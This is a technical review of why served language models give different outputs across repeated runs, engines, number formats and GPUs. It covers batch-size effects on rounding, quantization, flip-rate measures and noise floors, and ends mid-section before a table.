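# Nondeterminism and Numerical Drift in Language Model Outputs Across Task Types

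## How a served model produces an answer, and how changed answers are counted

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt, on its weights (the billions of numbers set during training), and on the serving stack, which is the hardware, inference software, number formats and settings used to run the model. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore produce different text, even when the operator has turned off all deliberate randomness. Nondeterminism is variation between repeated runs when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. Numerical drift is a change in outputs caused by a change in how the arithmetic is done, when the model and prompt stay the same.

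Many of these differences are trivial changes in phrasing, but some turn a correct answer to a mathematics problem into a wrong one, or a safe reply into an unsafe one. Published estimates of how often that happens disagree, partly because the studies count different things.

### The path of one request

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, as of August 2025. The engine first splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. When the scheduler admits the request, the model processes all the prompt tokens, usually in one pass, in a stage called prefill. The engine may split the prefill into chunks for long prompts. During prefill, the attention layers compute a "key" and a "value" vector for every token. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache, in blocks of 16 tokens by default, to be used when processing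 later tokens.

At the last position of the prompt, the model outputs logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The engine uses them to choose a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. From here on, in the decode stage, each pass processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the KV cache. The loop stops at an end-of-text token, a length limit or a stop string set by the user.

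A decode pass has to load all the model's weights, which is wasteful if it produces only one token for one user, so the engine runs many requests together in a batch. vLLM updates the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones, so an answer of several hundred tokens can pass through hundreds of batches of varying size. The engine lays all the sequences end to end and uses masks to confine each request to its own tokens, so no text leaks between users. However, the batch size can determine how the GPU splits up its long sums, and because computers round after each addition, a different split can give a slightly different total.

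### What temperature 0 removes

Temperature controls how the engine chooses a token from the logits. Above 0, the engine samples at random, favouring tokens with higher scores. At 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes random sampling but does not guarantee that the logits will be the same in the next run.

Whether a small difference matters depends on the logit margin g, the gap between the best and second-best scores. If a second run shifts the best token's score by d₁ and the runner-up's by d₂, the runner-up overtakes when d₂ − d₁ is larger than g. For example, scores of 14.20 and 14.15 have a margin of 0.05, so the order changes if the first falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.03. The same shifts would not change the order if the margin were 3.

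The margin can also be exactly zero, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds large logits to values some distance apart. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 54 combinations of model and text and found an exact tie for first place at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps. Engines break these ties differently. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that PyTorch takes the token with the lowest ID, while in the LMDeploy engine the winner depended on which parallel thread finished first.

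One changed token is often enough to change everything after it, because the model conditions each new token on the text so far. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment that requested 1,000 completions about the physicist Richard Feynman from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all at temperature 0, and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

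Thinking Machines Lab argues that the server in that experiment was deterministic in the narrow sense that it would do exactly the same arithmetic if given exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only one request, and the load from other users determines the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same behaviour in SGLang, another open-source engine, and attributes it to changing batches and to the reuse of cached prompt prefixes.

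### Three causes, and what each does to the weights

Changed outputs can come from a rounding-order change, a precision change or a setting difference.

In a rounding-order change, the machine does the same sums with the same stored weights and precision, but in a different order. A change in batch size, GPU count or GPU model can cause this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists GPU count and model among the sources of changed responses.

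A precision change moves some of the numbers to another format, typically from 16 bits to 8 or 4. This is called quantization when the new format is coarser. Switching to 8-bit weights rounds the weights, so the model that runs differs slightly from the one that was trained. Switching to an 8-bit KV cache leaves the weights unchanged and rounds only the stored keys and values. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) found no sign that rounding the cache had a smaller effect than rounding the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model. The 8-bit cache changed the grade of 3.36% of 3,380 benchmark items, and 8-bit weights changed 3.38%.

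Differences in software settings can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, and they don't involve rounding. Pape and colleagues ran identical 16-bit models in several engines and traced some of the largest gaps to software defaults. Ollama, an engine popular on personal computers, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt. A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.47% on grade-school mathematics problems in the reference software and 61.87% in Ollama. Turning off the penalty recovered 11.67 points, and removing the extra token in a separate test recovered 7.35. Anyone who knows about these defaults can correct them, so counting their effects as floating-point noise would be misleading.

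Changing the inference engine can introduce several causes of numerical drift at once. Moving a model from Hugging Face's transformers library to llama.cpp changes both the order of the sums and the precision of some calculations, because llama.cpp adds up intermediate products in 32 bits. The same weights may therefore produce different outputs on different engines.

### Three ways to count a change

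Suppose a researcher runs the same questions twice and grades every answer right or wrong. The text change rate is the share of questions whose generated text differs in at least one token. The flip rate is the share whose grade differs, in either direction. The net accuracy change is the second run's accuracy minus the first's. With a consistent grader, the flip rate cannot exceed the text change rate and is usually far lower, since most rewordings do not change the final answer.

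Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in two runs and gets 80 right in the first. In the second, 5 of those 80 come out wrong and 5 of the other 20 come out right. Accuracy is 80% both times, so the net change is zero, but the flip rate is 10% because ten answers changed between right and wrong. The aggregate score doesn't reflect these changes, though they would affect people who asked those ten questions.

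Gains and losses can nearly cancel in real comparisons too. With Rane's 8-bit cache, 63 items changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, compared with one run of the unchanged configuration. That is 124 flips, but a net gain of two correct answers out of 3,380 items.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, made "flips" a familiar measure for language models. They compared 16-bit models with compressed versions under six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They claimed only that, as far as they knew, nobody had identified flips as an effect of model compression. They cite "label loyalty", which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021 to score compressed BERT models (an earlier kind of language model) by agreement with the original. Felicio describes label loyalty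 as a flip rate and points to related measures from earlier work on retrained models, called "churn" (2016) and "negative flips" (2021). Although the idea of counting changed decisions is older, the paper can fairly be credited with the measure as people now apply it to large language models.

Dutta and colleagues also explain why gains and losses nearly cancel. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. They suggest that wrong answers change more often because models are less sure of them. In Llama2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probability gap between the top two options averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became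 correct to offset the losses.

They do not claim that every flip is harmful. They call a flip count "only a warning", and accuracy may be enough if the intended use closely resembles the benchmark.

Their definition leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, include these by counting any change in the model's top option, as does *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). In Blagojevich and Sunderland's study, a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model changed its top option on 3.20% of 31,275 questions, or about 1,000. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong. The net loss was six questions, so 430 must have gone from wrong to right, and the remaining 135 or so went from one wrong answer to another. Counting only changes between right and wrong lowers the flip rate for the same run to about 2.8%. Felicio uses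 "flip rate" to mean the share of single token positions at which the top token changes, which is not comparable with either of the other two measures.

### How high a flip rate can go

Two accuracies alone already confine the flip rate to a range. Let the runs have accuracies a and b, and let s be the share of questions that both get right. Then a − s of the questions go from right to wrong, b − s go from wrong to right, and

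flip rate = (a − s) + (b − s) = a + b − 2s.

The share s cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, so the flip rate is at least |a − b|. Because s cannot be negative, the flip rate is at most a + b. If a and b add up to more than 1, the two sets of right answers must overlap by at least a + b − 1, which lowers the maximum flip rate to 2 − a − b.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with human observers, measures the share of trials on which two observers are both right or both wrong. The flip rate is one minus that share. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) applies the lower bound to a chance-corrected version of the same measure and concludes that two classifiers with very different accuracies can never show high agreement.

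Applied to scores that Pape and colleagues report for pairs of engines, the bounds come out as follows.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy in the two engines | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.39% and 94.31% | 0.08% | 11.30% |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA (difficult science questions) | 35.86% and 38.89% | 3.03% | 74.75% |
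| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.71% and 13.14% | 4.57% | 30.85% |

The ceiling on the flip rate is low when both runs score near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 99% of a set of harmful prompts safely in each of two runs, at most 2% of the outcomes can differ, however much the text changes. The same ceiling applies if both runs score 1% on a test. If both runs score 50%, the flip rate can be as high as 100%. A flip rate of 2% may therefore be the maximum on one task and far below it on another, so comparing flip rates between tasks means little without the accuracies.

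The actual flip rate can be far below the ceiling because runs of the same model mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. If two runs with accuracies a and b made their errors independently, the expected flip rate would be a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), or about 24% when both are 86% accurate. Rane's model had roughly that accuracy, and its 8-bit cache flipped 3.36% of answers.

### Why a comparison needs a noise floor

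A flip rate measures how many grades differ between two runs, but not why they differ. Suppose an operator switches to 8-bit weights, reruns a benchmark and sees 2% of the grades flip. Some grades might also have flipped if the operator had only restarted the old configuration. The flip rate between runs of an unchanged configuration is the noise floor, and without it the operator cannot tell how much of the 2% the new weights caused.

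Random gains and losses tend to cancel out in net accuracy, but a flip rate counts both as changes, so background noise can only raise it.

Blagojevich and Sunderland write that a typical test of a compressed model also tends to change the engine, the server process, the way requests share batches, and sometimes the GPU routine. One library silently selected the routine according to which software packages it could import. In earlier experiments by Dutta and colleagues, SmoothQuant ran in a different engine from all the other compression schemes, so differences between its results and theirs may be partly due to the engine.

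A floor measures how often answers change when the configuration stays the same, and it can be measured in more than one way. A restart floor compares fresh processes that run identical settings. A scheduling floor compares runs that receive the same requests in a different order, which is closer to how a server receives live traffic. Rane's test of prefix caching, the reuse of stored results for prompts that begin alike, shows why a floor is needed. Turning the feature on flipped 1.62% of grades, but reordering the requests with nothing switched on flipped 1.72%. A floor is an estimate, and one pair of runs is a poor basis for it. When Rane built a floor from a single pair that happened to agree unusually well, the test rejected a configuration that nobody had altered.

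Researchers usually subtract the floor from the observed rate and call the rest the excess. This is slightly rough, since an item that noise and the change both flip returns to its original grade and isn't counted, but at rates of a few per cent this hardly matters. Blagojevich and Sunderland also insist on reporting the floor and the excess separately. They class flips between identically configured servers as a defect to fix because these bring no benefit, whereas an operator can decide whether the memory saved by compression is worth the flips that come with it.

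## Theory and kernel tests: how infrastructure changes the arithmetic

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fixed number of digits. Because the digits are limited, the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. In bfloat16, the numbers between 256 and 512 lie 2 apart, so the sum of 256, 1 and 1 depends on where the addition starts:

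(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The second 1 is lost to rounding in the same way. The second line adds the two 1s first, and their sum is large enough to change the result.

Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers after each of 10,000 random shuffles and got 102 different totals. The numbers were four values between 1 and 0.0000000001 and their negatives, so the true sum is zero, and every total was within 10⁻¹⁶ of it. By comparison, a language model adds thousands of products to compute a single number in one layer.

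### Number formats

Common formats divide their bits differently between the exponent, which determines the range, and the fraction, which determines the precision. The last column gives the gap between 1 and the next larger number. The gap between neighboring numbers grows roughly in proportion to their size.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Relative step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000012% |
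| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.098% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 0.78% |
| FP8, E4M3 variant | 4 | 3 | 12.5% |
| FP8, E5M2 variant | 5 | 2 | 25% |
| FP4, E2M1 variant | 2 | 1 | 50% |

BF16 has the same range as FP32, but the gaps between its values are eight times as wide as in FP16. FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so engines store a shared scale factor with each block of FP4 numbers.

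When GPUs multiply 16-bit matrices, they typically keep the running total in 32 bits, according to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021). Some newer GPUs round parts of that total to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this for BF16 by default.

A precision change and a rounding-order change therefore introduce initial differences of very different sizes. Moving a weight to E4M3 can shift it by about 6%, half a step. Adding 32-bit products in a different order may shift the total by less than one part in a million. But the GPU usually rounds the finished total to 16 bits before passing it to the next operation, which can enlarge the difference. For example, two orders of addition might give 1.0039061 and 1.0039064. The midpoint between 1 and the next BF16 number, 1.0078125, is 1.00390625, so the first total rounds down to 1 and the second rounds up to 1.0078125. A difference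 of 0.0000003 has become one of 0.0078. Most totals are not close to a midpoint and round to the same number either way, so a rounding-order change typically leaves the large majority of values identical and shifts a few by a whole step.

### Where the order changes

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs for one operation, dividing the work among its cores. Thinking Machines Lab names normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention as the three operations in a language model that contain long sums. The other operations treat each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect them.

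Normalisation rescales each token's vector by its average magnitude, which requires a sum over the whole vector. Usually one core handles each vector in full, and extra tokens mean more vectors per core. When there are fewer tokens than cores, some cores are idle, and a fast kernel may split each vector among several cores and then add the subtotals. This can happen when load falls, or after a move to a GPU with more cores, because some cores are then idle at larger batch sizes than before.

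In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output grid into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. The kernel may then split the sums as well, a technique called split-K. Small batches can also lead the library to use a different hardware instruction, which has its own internal order of addition. In one design, stream-K, even a request's position in the batch affects its result. Load usually triggers these changes, but the best tile and instruction also depend on the GPU model and library version.

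Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. During decoding, each request supplies only one new token, which leaves little work to divide by token, so kernels commonly divide the KV cache among cores instead. With 1,000 cached tokens and a four-way split, each core handles 250. If a kernel sets the number of splits to fill the GPU, that number changes with load.

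The arithmetic can also depend on how an engine splits a prompt. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and treats cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Processing the same 128 tokens together takes four. Chunked prefill or a reused prefix can therefore change the arithmetic even when the load is constant, although in Rane's test prefix caching changed no more grades than reordering the requests did.

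Running a model too large for one GPU adds another stage of addition. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices and computes a subtotal, and the GPUs then add their subtotals. A sum of 8,192 products is split into two groups of 4,096 on two GPUs and eight groups of 1,024 on eight, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the products are grouped. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't discuss these sums in detail, noting only that the same principles apply. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) cites a project that keeps the same order of addition for any number of GPUs.

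Finally, the libraries choose kernels according to the shape of the input and the hardware. PyTorch does not guarantee that a matrix product computed in a batch will match the same product computed alone, or that results will match across releases or platforms. The forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* includes a passage from the manual for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. The passage guarantees identical bits on every run of one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, but not across versions. That wording dates from an old release, but a separate warning from NVIDIA also lists GPU architecture, thread count and memory layout as factors that can change the bits. In the thread *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a user named Icey reports running the same program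 on two machines and getting 32-bit totals that differed by about 0.000015 or 0.00003.

### Batch size and the 1,000-request test

Some GPU kernels add up results from thousands of threads in the order the threads finish, which is unpredictable, but a typical forward pass (one run of the network from tokens to logits) uses none of these kernels. In a September 2025 post, Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the popular explanation for changing outputs, unpredictable thread order, is wrong. Multiplying the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times gave identical bits every time.

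A second test changed the batch size. Multiplying the first row of a matrix alone gave different results from multiplying it together with 2,047 other rows. The largest difference was 1,669, but the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 and their products largely cancelled, which exaggerates rounding error. Running the script again on the same machine and software gives the same difference. Each calculation is repeatable, but which calculation the GPU does depends on the batch size, which varies with server load.

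The 1,000 requests about Richard Feynman tested this diagnosis on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, with its reasoning mode off and answers of 1,000 tokens. The requests produced 80 distinct texts, and the most frequent appeared only 78 times, so no single answer dominated. When the team repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

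That second run is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause removed the whole effect. But the experiment used only one prompt and one model, so we can't infer from 80 in 1,000 how often answers change in general. LMSYS gives a matching account, but it takes the diagnosis from the Thinking Machines Lab post, so it isn't independent support. Randomness can still enter after the forward pass, as it does when LMDeploy breaks exact ties.

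### Does rounding error behave like random noise?

It would be convenient to treat these small differences as random static. Suppose each logit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two logits then has standard deviation σ√2, and the runner-up overtakes a leader with margin g with probability

P = Φ(−g / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

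Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, compared this formula's predictions with GPU results, using random matrices rather than a language model. Each of 10,000 trials multiplied a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix to get 1,024 outputs, which stood in for logits, once alone and once in a batch of 16. The formula predicted that the top output would change in 1.36% of trials in BF16, where the measured σ was 0.00117, and in 0.17% of trials in FP16. Yashwanth observed no changes in either format.

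Yashwanth explains this by correlation between the errors. If the errors in the top two logits have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.99, that is a tenth of the value for independent errors. The two scores mostly rise and fall together, so they tend to keep their order. As evidence, Yashwanth computed the covariance matrix of the outputs and found that off-diagonal entries made up 9.03% of the total in BF16 and 47.22% in FP16. With independent noise and unlimited data, those entries would be zero.

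Those percentages don't establish correlation. With 1,024 outputs, there are more than a million off-diagonal entries, and estimating each from 10,000 trials introduces a small random error. Independent Gaussian noise would produce a ratio of about 89%, well above either measured figure.

Exact ties could also explain the missing changes. The formula gives a tied pair a 50% chance of changing order. The two predictions differ by a factor of eight, exactly the ratio between a BF16 step and an FP16 step, while the measured noise differs by a factor of only 2.2. This is expected if nearly all the predicted changes came from ties, which become more common in proportion to the step size. But PyTorch always picks the lowest-numbered entry in a tie, so the winner stays the same unless an error changes one of the two values. Such errors are rare if most outputs are bit-for-bit identical in both calculations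 and a few jump by a whole step. Yashwanth doesn't report what share of outputs changed at all, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Either way, the simple Gaussian formula overestimated the changes in the experiment, so anyone using it to predict how often tokens will change should be wary. The experiment is also only weak evidence that such changes are rare in language models. Zero changes in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, and at that rate per token, roughly a quarter of 1,000-token answers would contain a change. Errors in a real model also pass through dozens of layers, while the experiment tested a single multiplication.

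### Swapping one INT8 kernel

INT8 models allow a cleaner test because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. In the models that Chen studied, both the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) are 8-bit integers, with separate scale factors to convert the results back. No product exceeds 128 × 127 = 16,256. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 132,104 such products without overflowing, and the longest sum in these models has 12,288. Any order of addition therefore gives the same total, which is the "alibi" of the paper's title.

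If two INT8 kernels give different outputs from the same inputs, the difference must arise after the sum, when each kernel multiplies the total by two scale factors, a and w, and rounds to BF16. One kernel may compute (total × a) × w where another computes total × (a × w), and the results can round differently.

Chen compared two kernels that vLLM offers for the same job, one from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and one written in the Triton language, on a single RTX 4090. Given identical inputs, the kernels' outputs differed in 188 of the 196 linear layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The differences affected around five outputs in a million and never exceeded one BF16 step. When Chen set all the scale factors to powers of two, the outputs matched in all 196 layers, and in all 252 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, which adds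 no rounding error except at extreme values.

With the original scales and greedy decoding, none of 64 continuations from the smaller model matched across the two kernels, a text change rate of 100%. In a smaller run, each kernel reproduced its own eight texts exactly after a restart, so the restart floor was zero. An operator who tested only by restarting would see a stable system, even though a software update that selected the other kernel could change every text. Hardware checks and environment variables determine which kernel runs when the engine loads, and researchers seldom report it in published results.

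Rounding the weight scales to powers of two also made the generated texts match, in all 8 cases on the smaller model and all 16 on the larger. This is strong causal evidence for this pair of kernels on this GPU. It does not extend to whole engines, where SGLang still matched vLLM on only one of eight texts because attention and other parts of the model remain in floating point.

For contrast, Chen compared two FP8 kernels, whose running totals do round. The share of outputs that differed rose from 8.2% for sums of 512 products to 52.7% for sums of 32,768, while the INT8 share stayed between 1.9 and 7.6 per million over the same range. The comparison is imprecise because the two experiments used different kernel pairs and input designs, and the INT8 experiment found only 18 differing outputs in total. Still, the gap is several orders of magnitude, which fits the theory that error from rounding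 within a sum grows with the sum's length, while error from rounding afterward does not.

In the first power-of-two models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 157%. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, traced almost all of this increase to mistakenly changing the scales without rounding the weights again to match. Correctly rebuilt models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters had perplexities between 0.28% lower and 0.48% higher than the ordinary INT8 versions, and the two kernels produced identical text on all eight prompts at each size.

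### Running with and without the KV cache

A model can generate text without a KV cache by reprocessing the whole text for every new token. This is mathematically equivalent to using the cache, but the kernels and the order of addition differ. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without the cache in FP16 on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 700 grade-school mathematics problems, five random seeds and three ways of choosing tokens. The text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, usually from the first token compared. They attribute this to FP16 rounding, mainly because no tokens differed when they reran 600 examples per model in FP32.

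The FP32 result is informative, but rounding is a doubtful explanation for the 100%. In the FP16 half of the same comparison, the reported flip rate was only about 1.1%. The average divergence between the two sets of token probabilities was about a hundred times larger in the main experiment (10.7 to 12.8) than in this comparison (about 0.11), even though the models and format were the same. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B's internal vectors with and without the cache were almost unrelated at the first layer of the first decoding step, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. Chodavarapu and Xu put the rounding error of a single dot product at 0.036%, which could hardly produce such a large difference.

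Accuracy was also higher with the cache in eight of nine conditions, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would favour one side. A programming error in the run without the cache, such as giving each token the wrong position, could produce all of these results, and the experiments do not rule out such an error.

The smaller figure is more believable, and Chen reports a comparable one. With the kernel held fixed, the top token differed at 8.6% of positions between generating a text step by step and processing the finished text in one pass. Using power-of-two scales reduced this to 2.9%, and Chen could not find the cause of the remaining differences. Cached and uncached generation seem to differ numerically, but nothing here supports the claim that FP16 rounding alone changes every answer at or near its start.

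### From a changed bit to a changed grade

Chen measured how small numerical differences between two INT8 kernels affected a model's output. About five layer outputs in a million differed between the kernels. When both kernels processed the same fixed text, the top token differed at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%, mostly where the logit margin was small. When each generated freely, all 64 texts differed. A difference of one BF16 step in a handful of layer outputs was enough to change every text, so the size of the original error predicts very little about its effect on the generated text.

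Kernel tests cannot reliably distinguish a faulty kernel from a sound one. In the follow-up study, Chen planted faults in a reference calculation and ran the checks that the earlier paper had proposed for deciding whether two kernels are interchangeable. The checks missed four of the five faults in the scaling and rounding stage, because each of the four moved an output by at most one step and the checks have to allow a one-step difference between sound kernels. Chen withdrew the claim that the checks can establish whether kernels are interchangeable.

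None of these experiments measures how often a right answer becomes wrong. Yashwanth's had no questions to answer, and Chen graded no tasks and points out that two different texts may be equally good. Chodavarapu and Xu graded answers, but they cut each one off at 128 tokens, and accuracy never rose above 6.6%. For Mistral-7B with greedy decoding, accuracy was 6.6% with the cache and 2.0% without it, so between 4.6% and 8.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, even though every text changed. The model got most of the problems wrong both times, so this flip rate is a poor guide to tasks that it can normally do.

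## Experiments that change one thing at a time: mathematics, multiple choice and code

Rane graded the model's answers, which the kernel tests did not do. Rane ran Qwen3 4B Instruct in BF16 with greedy decoding, using vLLM on one consumer graphics card. The 3,380 questions came from five public benchmarks: 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 500 harder competition-style problems (MATH500), 1,140 general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 421 short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

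Rane ran the reference configuration five times, three times in fresh processes with the requests in the same order and twice with the requests shuffled. Nine more runs each changed one setting:

- Four runs turned on prefix caching, processed long prompts in chunks of at most 512 tokens, cut the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 128 to 16, or turned off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time.
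- Three runs used speculative decoding. A cheap method guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it would have chosen itself. The guesses came from repeated phrases in the text, from a small add-on network called EAGLE-3, or from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model.
- Two runs stored the KV cache or the weights in 8 bits (FP8).

The first seven settings would leave every greedy answer unchanged if computers did not round, so Rane calls them the exact features. Counters in the engine showed that each feature was in use. Rane also regraded 10,140 stored outputs and reran 421 generated programs, and no grade changed, which rules out the graders as a source of noise.

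### Seven exact features and two 8-bit formats

Restarting the reference flipped 1.38% of the grades, and reordering the requests flipped 1.72%. The exact features flipped between 1.47% and 1.78%, so none was distinguishable from reordering. Three of the features exceeded the restart rate by more than chance would explain, but so did both shuffled runs, which changed no settings. A researcher who had only the restart rate for comparison might have blamed the features.

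The 8-bit cache and 8-bit weights each flipped about twice as many grades, 3.36% and 3.38%. Accuracy barely changed. The reference scored 85.94%, and the largest change in any configuration was a gain of 0.42 points, from speculative decoding with EAGLE-3.

Many more texts changed than grades. Restarts changed 24.6% of the texts, reordering 29.0%, and the two 8-bit formats 54.2% and 55.4%. In each case, about one in every 16 to 18 changed texts also got a different grade. So in the pooled results from all five benchmarks, lower precision seems to change more grades because it changes more texts, not because each changed text is more likely to get a different grade.

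One GSM8K problem shows how a flip happens. The model correctly answered 26 after all three restarts. With prefix caching on, the first 46% of the text was identical, but the model then added one word while restating a sentence, and the reasoning that followed ended at 13.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar test of prefix caching on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using five separate sets of 200 GSM8K problems. Turning the cache on changed 34% to 47% of the texts. Average accuracy changed little compared with the variation between sets, because harmful and beneficial changes roughly cancelled out. This extends the pattern to models about twice the size of Rane's, though only for one feature and one benchmark.

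### Rates by benchmark

Rane's flip rates differ much more between benchmarks than between the exact features.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reordered requests | Exact features | 8-bit cache | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.31–1.59% | 1.39–1.79% | 2.48% | 2.53% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 5.87–6.27% | 4.53–6.53% | 6.60% | 7.13% |
| MMLU | 1,140 | 0.32–0.41% | 0.15–0.41% | 2.63% | 2.57% |
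| HumanEval | 164 | 0.41–1.42% | 0.41–1.02% | 4.88% | 2.64% |
| MBPP | 257 | 0.78–1.43% | 1.04–1.82% | 3.89% | 4.54% |

Rane attributes the high rates on MATH500 to answer length. Answers could run to 4,096 tokens, so a single changed token has many chances to alter the result. In an exploratory analysis, flips were also concentrated among answers with small logit margins. Differences in difficulty may also contribute, since a benchmark with accuracy near 100% leaves less room for flips. However, Rane reports accuracy only for the five benchmarks combined.

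The 8-bit formats change the ranking. On MATH500, the 8-bit cache flipped only about half a point more than reordering did, or two or three problems out of 500. A researcher who tested the cache only on MATH500 could easily have concluded that it made no difference. On MMLU, reordering flips almost nothing, and the same cache flipped about seven times as many answers. MMLU accounts for nearly half of the cache's excess over the scheduling floor.

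The programming figures need more caution because one HumanEval problem is 0.61% of the benchmark, so the rates for the exact features amount to one to two problems at most. The 8-bit cache flipped eight problems and the 8-bit weights about four, which is too small a difference to show that one format is worse for code. Both formats flipped clearly more problems than the exact features on both programming benchmarks, so the general increase is more credible than any single figure.

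### What happens when the order of addition is fixed

Rane then repeated all fourteen runs with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of addition. If the exact features change answers only by changing that order, their flips should disappear. Flips caused by an 8-bit format should remain, because the format rounds the stored numbers themselves, and fixing the order cannot restore the lost digits.

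The results matched this prediction. Restarts, shuffled requests and all seven exact features reproduced the reference text token for token on all 3,380 questions. With no changes observed, the true rate of change is probably below 0.09%. The 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of the grades and 8-bit weights flipped 3.43%, and each changed more than half of the texts.

This separates the effects of rounding order from those of precision more cleanly than any other work in the literature on graded tasks. It also explains why prefix caching and speculative decoding, which do different things, flipped grades at nearly the same rate with ordinary kernels. Both changed how the sums were grouped, as a different request order does. Rane restricts the result to this version of vLLM and warns that on another GPU a feature could fall back on an ordinary kernel.

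The experiment also shows a problem with subtracting a noise floor. With ordinary kernels, subtraction attributes 1.65 points of flips to the 8-bit cache. With the floor at zero, the cache flips 3.91%. If noise and lower precision affected unrelated questions, the two together should have flipped about 5.5% with ordinary kernels, but they flipped 3.36%.

The likely reason is that both mostly affect the same fragile questions. Suppose an early changed token amounts to a fresh attempt at a problem that the model solves on 80% of attempts. Two attempts then receive different grades with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, whether a different batch, an 8-bit cache or both caused the new attempt, so adding a second cause hardly raises the rate. The excess of 1.65 points is therefore a fair estimate of the extra flips an operator would see after adopting the 8-bit cache on an ordinary server, but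 it is less than half the share of answers that the format can change by itself.

### Changing the GPUs

Rane kept the same GPU throughout. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran vLLM on two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), with two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated all twelve configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

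All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics competition), MATH500 and the three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve BF16 configurations with greedy decoding, and the average standard deviation of answer length.

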